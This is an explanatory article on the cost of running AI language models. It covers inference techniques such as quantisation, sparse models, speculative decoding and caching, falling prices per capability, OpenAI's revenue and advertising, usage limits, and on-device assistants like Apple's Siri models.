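Very long reasoning also makes each token more expensive, because the reasoning goes into the KV cache. If the example model starts with an almost empty cache and reasons for 100,000 tokens, the cache holds 50,000 tokens on average. Reading it adds $0.69 per million tokens, as much as the user's share of the cost of reading the weights in a batch of 100.

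In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that tasks on its Intelligence Index cost an average of $0.82 with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score as Astra at maximum effort, but it used 78,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, and cost $7.63. The price per token therefore doesn't show which model is cheaper for a given task.

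Nor is the cheapest answer always the cheapest correct answer. Erol (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measures the expected cost of getting a correct solution, which for independent attempts is:

cost of a correct answer = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt is correct

If a small model costs 0.2 cents per attempt and is right 5% of the time, a correct answer costs 4 cents on average. With a large model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 80% of the time, a correct answer costs 2.5 cents. Erol found that small models were the most economical for basic calculations, large ones for questions that require a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems. This calculation assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. A chatbot user who can't will accept a wrong one, and the provider saves money on that answer.

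### How providers cut the cost

The most direct way to save money is to serve a smaller model. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. A distilled model learns many of the larger model's habits and skills but has fewer parameters for storing facts, which fits Erol's finding about knowledge. The loss in factual accuracy can be modest, as GPT-5.6 Luna scored not far behind the larger Sol on OpenAI's factual tests. OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

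Quantisation keeps the same parameters but stores each one with fewer bits. The chips then have fewer bytes to read, and many can also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's model gives these results:

| Bits per parameter | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

The table covers cost and speed, not accuracy. Rounding changes the model's calculations slightly. The effect is usually small at 8 bits, but at 4 bits or fewer it depends more on the model and the rounding method. Customers can't tell the precision from a model's name, and different companies may serve the same open-weight model at different precisions. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which rates the services that provide access to models.

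Sparse models reduce the arithmetic needed for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has almost 700 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each one. In Erdil's results, it is nearly twice as fast as the dense Llama 3.1 405B and slightly cheaper.

The saving depends on having enough users. If a model uses one-eighth of its experts for each token, and different tokens need different experts, the chips read one-eighth of the experts for one user's token, about 74% for 10 users and practically all for 100. But the arithmetic per user stays at one-eighth. If the example model were sparse throughout, its lowest possible cost before counting context would fall from 28 cents per million tokens to about 3.5 cents, but only with a batch of 2,000 users instead of 250. A sparse model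 therefore especially suits a mass-market product.

A sparse model is generally weaker than a dense one with the same total number of parameters, but it can still give better results for the money. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Sparse models offered the best value at moderate and high cost levels, while dense models did so where accuracy was lowest. Many of the sparse models were also newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

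Speculative decoding makes a large model faster without changing the probability of any answer. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights once for several tokens. If the small model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. For example, if the small model picks a token 60% of the time and the large model would pick it 40% of the time, accepting two-thirds of those drafts brings the token's frequency down to 40%. After a rejection, the system picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does.

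How much this saves depends on how often the large model accepts a draft. If it accepts each token with probability a, then a draft of n tokens yields on average:

tokens per pass = (1 − aⁿ) ÷ (1 − a)

If the small model drafts five tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with a probability of 0.8, each pass of the large model yields an average of 3.4 tokens. If each step of the small model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large one, text appears about 2.2 times as fast as it would from the large model alone. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% in pairs of Llama models. At 80%, his full model predicts that Llama 3 70B would generate text 66% faster at the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast.

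Prompt caching saves the chips from processing the whole conversation again with every new message. The provider keeps the KV cache from the previous turn and loads it when the next message arrives, which leaves the model's calculation essentially unchanged. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of its normal input price. Processing a 20,000-token history therefore costs 0.8 cents with caching and 16 cents without.

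Agents benefit even more from the discount for cached text, because they reread files and their own earlier work at every step. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index. Its 27,000 output tokens accounted for about $1.35 of that, at $50 per million. Most of the other $1.91 or so must have gone on input, even with cached text discounted by 90%.

Some providers also shrink the KV cache. DeepSeek-V3 is designed to store a compressed version of it, so serving long contexts at low speed costs about a sixth as much as with Mistral Large 2. Other methods, applied after a model is trained, discard or round parts of the cache and can reduce accuracy. A user might notice only that the chatbot has missed a detail from much earlier in the conversation.

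### OpenAI's savings on guest users

In June 2026 OpenAI engineers told colleagues that they had cut inference costs by more than half. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* attributes this to The Information, which cited a person familiar with the discussions. The reduction applied to responses for people who use ChatGPT without an account, and OpenAI then needed only a few hundred Nvidia GPUs to serve them.

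If OpenAI used 300 of the chips in the example, with 100 users in every batch and short contexts, they could generate 480,000 tokens a second. That is 1,600 answers of 300 tokens each second, or up to 138 million a day. At $4 an hour each, the chips would cost about $10.5 million a year. OpenAI's guest model probably has fewer than 500 billion parameters, which would lower the cost, but traffic varies during the day, so many batches would not be full.

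The report omits OpenAI's method and the number of chips it had needed before. Better batching would not change the answers, but a smaller or more heavily rounded model might, so the effect on quality is unknown. Guests can use only a few of ChatGPT's features, so the savings may not extend to subscribers who use long documents and agents. Still, engineering alone could plausibly produce a gain of this size. The Decoder also reports that DeepSeek released an open-source method that speeds up inference requests by 60% to 85%.

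### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Savings like these, together with better training and better chips, quickly reduce the price of any given level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. On average, that price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on games.

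In their most striking example, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, about 725 times less. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time. The example is consistent with another of their findings, that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year initially and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

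Estimates of the average fall in price vary with the method. Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark, which matters because reasoning models use many more. They found that from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of completing a benchmark fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms and training, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

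The 13-fold figure is based on data from 2023 onwards. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the longer trend, back to 2021, depends on extrapolation and outside research. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that prices may have fallen faster than costs because investors have covered large losses at AI companies. Subsidies could explain part of the decline, but they can hardly explain a 725-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues also found rapid declines for open-weight models, which any provider can compete to serve. Another commenter pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, whose cost probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer.

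Recent releases continue the trend. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on its Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on that index ten weeks earlier. Even a price falling 75-fold a year would drop only to about 44% of its starting level in ten weeks. One pair of models on one index is weak evidence of the average rate, but OpenAI reported a similar result on LifeVal, its own test of difficult everyday tasks, where GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than GPT-6 Astra at about one-seventh of the cost.

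### Why the newest capability stays expensive

While a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, frontier models have tended to cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Developers used larger models and more reasoning to reach new levels of capability, which more than offset those savings. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

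Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors offer it too, which would help explain why prices fall so steeply at first. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needed fewer tokens, so at maximum effort a task on the Intelligence Index cost only about 60% more.

Higher spending on each answer explains only part of AI's improvement. Gundlach and colleagues linked about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond to higher spending, but much less of it in mathematics and programming. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured how quickly the length of tasks that models can do is growing, excluding results that cost too much. Even with the strictest cost limit, the doubling time stayed at around three months. One weakness of that analysis is that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given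 length. A new frontier model can also cost less than the last one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, while costing less than a third as much.

The rate at which prices fall gives a rough idea of how long a new capability takes to reach a free product. If the frontier model costs r times what a company will spend on a free answer, the wait is:

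months = 12 × log(r) ÷ log(yearly price fall)

If prices fall 13-fold a year, a capability that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in about 11 months, and one that costs a hundred times too much in about 22. At the 75-fold rate typical of new capabilities, the waits are about 6 and 13 months. The lags of the free ChatGPT defaults, 13 to 16 months for GPT-5.5 Instant and about five for GPT-5.6 Luna, are in the same range. The formula leaves out the time an answer takes, so a free product may still not offer a capability that needs several minutes of reasoning, even after the price has fallen far enough.

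## Revenue, advertising and scarce computing capacity

Falling costs eventually let a company put a given capability into a free product, but how soon also depends on how much money each user brings in. A $20 monthly subscription can pay for a lot of reasoning on a large model, while a free user brings in only a few cents from advertising. A shortage of chips is a separate constraint, because it forces a company to choose among free chat, paying customers and its own research.

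### Where OpenAI's money comes from

A small but growing minority of users pay. In July 2025 ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). By mid-2026 about 50 million of its 900 million weekly users paid, or under 6%, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the share at 8.5% by the third quarter, though part of the increase may come from business accounts if only the later figure counts them. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, thinks the number of paying users could quadruple from 50 million but expects them to remain a minority.

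Consumers also provide a shrinking share of OpenAI's revenue. At $20 a month each, the 35 million subscribers of July 2025 would have paid $8.4 billion a year, or 70% of OpenAI's revenue at the time. By March 2026 the consumer share was about 60%, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. The research firm Sacra now estimates that businesses provide more than half. OpenAI therefore has a growing reason to use its best models and its chips for companies.

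The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. He says in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times verified them. The table uses TechSpot's figures from those accounts, and "other costs" are what remains of the total after subtracting the other items.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
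| Cost of revenue, largely inference | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 |
| Other costs | 1.58 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 |

Revenue exceeded the cost of providing the service by $5.6 billion. Without research and development, the operating loss would have been $1.7 billion, so free users are probably not the main cause of the loss. However, Sacra estimates that inference cost $8.4 billion in 2025, which is more than the entire reported cost of providing the service. Either that estimate is too high or the accounts list some inference spending under another heading.

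OpenAI's revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, while its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. In six months it lost about as much as in all of 2025. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and lost $567 million.

At the end of November, OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The company also expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. It reportedly has $130 billion, so it could pay for more generous free service for a while, but this would add to losses that investors are already watching closely.

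### How much advertising a free user brings in

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026, and only Free and Go users see them. Within six weeks, annualized ad revenue was more than $100 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ad business hits US$1 billion annualized revenue run rate*. At the end of August it was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

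The latest figure for ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue is $3 billion. According to UDN's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, based it on Cyber Monday alone, one of the busiest days of the year for American retailers, and said she didn't want to oversell it. The pre-holiday rate of $2 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), is a better guide to an ordinary month. That is about 15 cents a month for each of roughly 1.1 billion free users, compared with 23 cents at the Cyber Monday rate.

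These averages probably hide large differences. OpenAI sells ads in about 90 countries, and advertisers usually pay more to reach people in rich ones. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses contained ads, mostly where the question suggested that the user might buy something (cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*).

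In April, OpenAI told investors that ads would bring in $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The 2026 forecast looks too high. Even if ads had earned at the $1 billion annual rate from February to August and at the $3 billion annual rate after that, they would bring in about $1.6 billion for the year.

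### What different models would cost per user

This example shows how much AI use 15 cents covers. All its inputs are assumptions. A user gets 200 answers a month, each 500 tokens long. A small model costs the company $0.40 per million tokens and a large one $10. With reasoning, the model writes another 5,000 tokens before each answer. The last column shows the cost for a lighter user.

| Model | Cost per answer | 200 answers a month | 80 answers a month |
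|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no reasoning | 0.02 cents | 4 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Small, with reasoning | 0.22 cents | 44 cents | 18 cents |
| Large, no reasoning | 0.5 cents | $1 | 40 cents |
| Large, with reasoning | 5.5 cents | $11 | $4.40 |

Lighter use is more typical. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans cites OpenAI's figure that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or an average of fewer than 84 a month.

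Advertising revenue of 15 cents a month easily covers the small model without reasoning. It falls just short of covering reasoning on every answer for the lighter user, and far short of covering the large model. But it would cover occasional reasoning on the small model. If the heavier user asked for reasoning in one answer out of ten, the monthly cost would be 8 cents. This is consistent with ChatGPT's free version, which offers a small model with an optional Think button.

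The table leaves out the cost of processing the user's messages and the earlier conversation. If each answer required 2,000 input tokens, each priced at a fifth of an output token, the heavier user would cost about 7 cents a month on the small model and $1.80 on the large one, without reasoning.

Serving 200 answers a month to each of 1.1 billion free users would cost about $530 million a year with the small model and $13.2 billion with the large one, both without reasoning. With reasoning on every answer, the large model would cost $145 billion. Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for all of OpenAI's inference in 2026, or about a dollar a month for each weekly user. That total includes subscribers and businesses, so the average free user must cost less than a dollar a month, but the public figures don't show how much less. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference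 while GPT-5 was its main model, but that figure also includes paying users.

Subscribers can pay for much more. In the example, a Plus subscriber's $20 covers 200 answers from the large model with reasoning, but an $8 Go subscription doesn't. That may be one reason Go comes with the same chat model as a free account.

A company might still give free users the large model if enough of them then subscribed. This would cost an extra 96 cents per free user each month. To cover that, about one free user in 21 would have to start paying $20 a month, before counting the cost of serving the new subscribers. It would also give users less reason to subscribe, since the main attraction of a paid plan is more use of better models.

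### What else the chips could do

Even a company with enough money can't always rent more chips when it wants them. If all its chips are busy, a free answer costs it what the same chip time would have earned elsewhere.

In the example above, $10 worth of chip time produces one million tokens on the large model or 25 million on the small one. A free user needs 100,000 tokens a month without reasoning. With that chip time, the company could serve 250 free users on the small model and earn $37.50 from ads, or serve ten on the large model and earn $1.50. It could also sell the large model's million tokens to a business. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its tokens as gross margin. At that margin, the million tokens would sell for $20. Free chat on a small model may be a good use of scarce chips, at least until every free user has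 been served, but free chat on a large one is a very poor use.

Research also needs chips. According to *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI paid Microsoft, then a major supplier of its computing, $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for serving customers in 2025. If most of that money paid for computing, OpenAI used considerably more of Microsoft's chips to develop models than to run them.

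A company can free up chips by closing a product. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora in March 2026, when it was concentrating on programmers and business customers. One estimate, reported by The Daily Upside, put Sora's running cost at $15 million a day. That would be about $5.5 billion a year, or almost three-quarters of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025.

### Whether demand is outgrowing the supply of chips

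In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. Its researchers imagined running one model, Kimi K2.6, on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips in use at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters and scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight points below GPT-5.5.

They first calculated what a rack of 72 chips could do in theory. For short requests, this was about 640,000 output tokens a second. They then compared their model with 111 real test runs and lowered the figure to 400,000. The result for all the chips depends heavily on how much text the model has to read:

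| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| Typical programming agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| Long programming session | 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Demand is harder to estimate. The researchers calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as it is used at Meta and Apple, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. This is potential demand, but actual use was also growing quickly. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had both been rising about tenfold a year, while capacity for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year.

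If those rates hold, the time until demand overtakes capacity is:

months = 12 × log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4)

For typical programming agents, with a capacity of 6 billion tokens a second, demand would reach capacity in about 5 to 38 months, depending on the demand estimate used. For long sessions, it would take 10 months at the low end of the demand range, while at the high end demand would already be eight times capacity. The estimates therefore support the idea of a coming shortage but leave its timing uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this series of articles as informal analysis representing the views of individual authors. The researchers also note that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's demand are.

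Ordinary chat would use little of the estimated computing capacity for general use. If 1.1 billion free users each received the example's 200 short answers a month, they would need about 42 million tokens a second on average, or 0.2% of that capacity. Adding 5,000 reasoning tokens to each answer would raise the share to about 2.3%. OpenAI has only part of the world's chips, its best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and traffic has peaks. Still, cost seems to be the main reason free chat doesn't use a model of this size. At Kimi's price of $4 per million output tokens, 200 short answers would cost 40 cents per user each month, well above what ads bring in.

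Agents could use up the chips because they read long texts and work for long periods. In a shortage, the researchers expect the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. They don't expect those users to get worse answers than before, since small models are improving so quickly. Free products could keep getting better while falling further behind the frontier.

Prices haven't followed that prediction so far. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from competitors. Supply has also grown faster than expected, at 4.6-fold a year for agents by Epoch AI's later measure, but this is still less than half the earlier growth rate of demand. A shortage can also show up as tighter limits on subscribers while listed prices stay the same.

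### How usage limits work as rationing

OpenAI first offered ChatGPT subscriptions as a way to ration access. Michigan Public quotes Turley as saying that the company wasn't "even trying to make money" when it launched them. Demand was overwhelming the service, and a paid plan kept it usable while giving deeper access to people willing to pay. In the spring of 2026, free users could still send only ten messages to the default model every five hours, or at most 48 a day, compared with up to 1,280 a day for Plus subscribers.

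Providers can ration computing capacity by capping the number of messages, moving people to a weaker model when they reach the cap, or giving each plan an allowance that larger models use up faster. They can also vary the limits by time of day. Anthropic has reduced its quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at quieter times, which uses chips that would otherwise sit idle at night.

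Usage allowances let a provider change how much a subscription buys without changing its price. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI admitted it had been undercounting GPT-6.2 usage since the model's launch the week before. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits about 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol. The same allowance therefore covered about 71% as much work as before with Astra and 80% as much with Sol.

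OpenAI didn't charge for the earlier undercount, and it let subscribers reset their limits once, whenever they chose. But Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI korrigiert GPT-6.2-Limits und bleibt intransparent* points out that customers couldn't check whether this was an error or a planned reduction. They can see what percentage of their allowance they have used, but not how much each task contributed. Anthropic's customers have the same problem. Someone who hits a limit sooner than last month can't tell whether they gave the model more work or the company changed how it counts usage.

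Limits also affect how people judge the technology. A subscriber worried about reaching a limit may choose a smaller model or less reasoning for a difficult task, and then blame "GPT-6.2" for the result. Altman has floated billing for AI by use, as with electricity. That would let anyone buy as much as they needed, but it would make each hard question visibly expensive.

### Whether advertising leads to better free models

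Evans thinks OpenAI wants ads to cover the cost of users who don't pay and also to make it possible to give them the newest and most expensive models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. Fidji Simo made a similar case as OpenAI's head of applications. MediaPost reports her view that offering the highest levels of intelligence is increasingly important for chatbots and takes money.

Ads could cover the cost of a large model for free users if the ad business grows as OpenAI hopes. Giving 1.1 billion free users the large model in the example, without reasoning, would require $13.2 billion a year in ad revenue, between six and seven times the rate before the holidays. The forecast of $100 billion would provide about $7.60 a month for each of today's free users. That is a very ambitious target for a business that hasn't finished its first year, but it is not impossible, since Google sells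 more than $80 billion of ads every quarter.

Google is also the best evidence for Evans's reading. Epoch AI noted that by December 2025 Google had added an "AI mode" to its search engine that ran on Gemini 3, its most advanced model at the time. A company with a large advertising business had put a frontier model in a free product. But Google could pay for this from a business it had built over decades, and it had a strong reason to stop people from moving their searches to ChatGPT.

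The opposing view is that advertising rewards companies for keeping people's attention. Jeff Hancock, who directs Stanford University's Tech and Impact Policy Center, told Michigan Public that ads give social media companies a reason to keep users scrolling. He sees a particular conflict with AI assistants, because a good one would work in the background and reduce people's screen time. A chatty model that invites another question shows more ads than an agent that spends an hour planning a holiday.

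The same incentive may favour speed, since a model that reasons for two minutes costs more and gives the user time to go elsewhere. But advertising can't be the only reason for preferring quick answers. OpenAI's removal of the router, which may reflect that preference, came two months before ChatGPT had any ads, and companies that sell subscriptions also want to keep their users.

Advertising also pays for some questions and not others. A question about running shoes may attract a sponsor, but a small model with a search tool can probably answer it well. A difficult question about a medical study or a proof may need a frontier model and attract no ads. If OpenAI compared the income from each type of question with the cost of answering it, it would have little reason to spend more on the hard ones. It might do so anyway to keep users loyal, since someone who gets a poor answer to a serious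 question may also stop asking the questions that attract ads.

The concern here is which model a company chooses to provide, not whether advertisers control its answers. OpenAI promises to label ads clearly, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT tells people, but a company can keep all of those promises while providing a small model. Anthropic has so far kept ads out of Claude.

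### OpenAI's "capability gap"

In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo argues that AI models can do far more than most people experience day to day. OpenAI calls this a "capability overhang". On this view, the models are already good enough to be much more useful, but better products and habits are needed.

OpenAI's main evidence comes from a January 2026 report that compared people on the same plan, Plus. A power user, meaning someone at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the typical subscriber, and almost three times as much per message. Both had access to the same models, so the difference can't come from price or from what OpenAI offered them.

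The difference in use may come from users' needs, though, since a programmer or an engineer has more problems that call for long reasoning than someone who mostly wants recipes. The figures don't show that the typical subscriber would gain anything by using seven times as much reasoning. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the report for treating the use of reasoning as a sign of productivity, and adds that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI.

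That benefit is less certain on a flat-rate plan. OpenAI equates seven times the reasoning with seven times the computing power. If typical Plus subscribers behaved like power users, the company would spend much more on each one while still receiving $20 a month. It would gain only if they stayed longer, moved to a more expensive plan or persuaded their employers to buy one.

Evans objects to the idea of a capability gap. He considers it a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear "product-market fit", meaning that it doesn't clearly meet a need its customers have. He argues that a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day. They may not know what to type into an empty box, or a chatbot may be the wrong kind of product for them.

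A poll of American adults by Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research gives him some support. Among those who had used AI in the past week, 58% had looked up information with it, but only 32% had used it for help with writing and 18% for technical tasks. Someone who mainly looks things up may notice little difference between a good small model and the best one. Epoch AI adds that models that are good at programming also tend to be good at finding information, so these users may still benefit from progress at the frontier.

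Evans and OpenAI could both be partly right, since many people may have little use for a frontier model while others have hard problems but don't know that a stronger model could help. The reported fall in ChatGPT's daily use under the router seems to support Evans's view, but the longer wait alone may explain it. A fairer test would give a random group of free users a stronger model that replies just as quickly, and see whether they bring it harder problems.

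## Assistants that run on phones and home computers

An AI company can avoid most of the cost of inference by running the model on the user's own phone or computer. The user has paid for the chip and pays for the electricity, so another answer costs the company almost nothing. The assistant can work without an internet connection, and private messages can stay on the device. But the model has to fit in the device's memory, and on a phone it has to share a small battery with the phone's other functions.

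### What fits in a phone

As in a data centre, the chip has to read the whole of a dense model for every token. The memory's speed therefore sets an upper limit on how fast the model can write:

tokens per second ≤ bytes read per second ÷ bytes of weights

The A19 Pro chip in the iPhone 17 Pro reads 76.8 gigabytes a second from memory, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). The phone has 12 gigabytes of working memory. The table shows what this speed and capacity allow for dense models stored at four bits (half a byte) per parameter.

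| Parameters | Size | Highest speed on an A19 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 51 tokens a second |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 19 tokens a second |
| 20 billion | 10 GB | 8 tokens a second |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Doesn't fit |
| 500 billion | 250 GB | Doesn't fit |

The 20-billion-parameter model would fit in memory only if the phone did almost nothing else, because the operating system and open apps also need several gigabytes. Even if the 500-billion-parameter model fitted, each token would take more than three seconds to generate.

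Long reasoning is slow on a phone because phone chips read memory slowly. Together, the eight data-centre chips in the earlier cost example read memory more than 800 times as fast as the A19 Pro. At 51 tokens a second, a 3-billion-parameter model would take 98 seconds to write 5,000 reasoning tokens before it began its answer.

Newer chips help somewhat. Apple (2026) says the A20 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, has 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro. That is about 115 gigabytes a second, or 77 tokens a second for the small model. The A20 Pro also has twice the AI processing power, which mainly speeds up reading the input. A 3-billion-parameter model needs about 60 trillion operations to process 10,000 tokens of email. That would take 1.7 seconds at the 35 trillion operations a second that MacRumors reports for the older chips' Neural Engine, and about 0.9 seconds at twice that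 rate. Real systems would take longer because they rarely reach a chip's peak speed.

Heat also limits long tasks. A phone has no fan, so it has to slow down when its chip gets too hot. In the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple moved the memory out of the path that carries heat away from the processor and enlarged the vapor chamber, a sealed metal part that spreads heat. Apple says the redesign raises sustained performance by up to 40%. A gain that large suggests heat held back the earlier phone during demanding work, though the figure isn't specific to language models.

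A phone battery stores roughly 15 to 20 watt-hours. If running a model drew 5 watts, which is only an assumption, continuous use would empty the battery in three to four hours. Short answers would use little of the charge, but an agent working all afternoon could use most or all of it.

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, has to index the user's messages, photos and files before it answers its first question. SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* reports that this took a couple of days on an iPhone left plugged in for hours at a time, and over a week on an iPad in normal use. Apple suggests keeping the phone plugged in longer to speed up indexing, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*.

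### Apple's models for phones and servers

Apple's system is the most thoroughly described of this kind. It uses five models, which Apple calls the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM).

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Phone, tablet or computer | Everyday tasks; 3 billion parameters, dense |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Devices with at least 12 GB of memory | Voices and dictation; 20 billion parameters, sparse |
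| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | General requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and use of tools |

AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, more than would seem to fit on a phone based on the table of phone-sized models. Apple stores them all in flash, the slower memory that also holds photos and apps, and copies only 1 to 4 billion into working memory at a time. At four bits each, 4 billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes.

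An ordinary mixture-of-experts model can choose different experts for every token, so it needs all of them in fast memory. Copying them from flash storage as needed would be too slow. At 3 gigabytes a second, copying 2 gigabytes would take two-thirds of a second. Doing this for every token would limit the model to 1.5 tokens a second, while doing it once at the start would cause only a short delay. Apple's model therefore chooses its experts when it reads the prompt and changes them only occasionally. Some "shared experts" stay in fast memory throughout, which further reduces copying.

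The phone can then generate text at the speed of a small model, at most 38 tokens a second with 4 billion active parameters or about 150 with 1 billion. But the model must use the same set of experts for a whole stretch of text. It is probably weaker than an ordinary sparse model with 20 billion parameters, though that model would barely fit on the phone.

A larger model on a phone doesn't necessarily give smarter answers. The features Apple lists for Core Advanced are more expressive voices and better dictation. In Apple's tests of both features, the model used just 1 billion active parameters.

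*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple and Google signed a multi-year agreement in January 2026 that lets Apple base its models on Gemini. Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice president, described the models as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". The article adds that Apple can draw on Google's experience of running such models on phones. Google introduced its own, Gemini Nano, in December 2023. The first versions had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, a similar size to Apple's. They were also distilled from larger Gemini models and stored at four bits per parameter.

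### How Siri divides the work

Siri AI handles as much of a request as it can on the phone and sends harder work to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers that process personal data without storing it. The Next Web describes three layers, in which the phone handles simple tasks, Apple's servers handle moderately complex ones and Google's servers handle the hardest. It reports that the model on Google's servers has 1.2 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 600 gigabytes, or 50 times the working memory of an iPhone 17 Pro.

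When someone asks Siri to find the restaurant a friend recommended, software that Apple calls the system orchestrator can search an index of messages on the phone. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* explains that most of this searching doesn't send personal information off the device. Users can export a report of the requests that went to servers.

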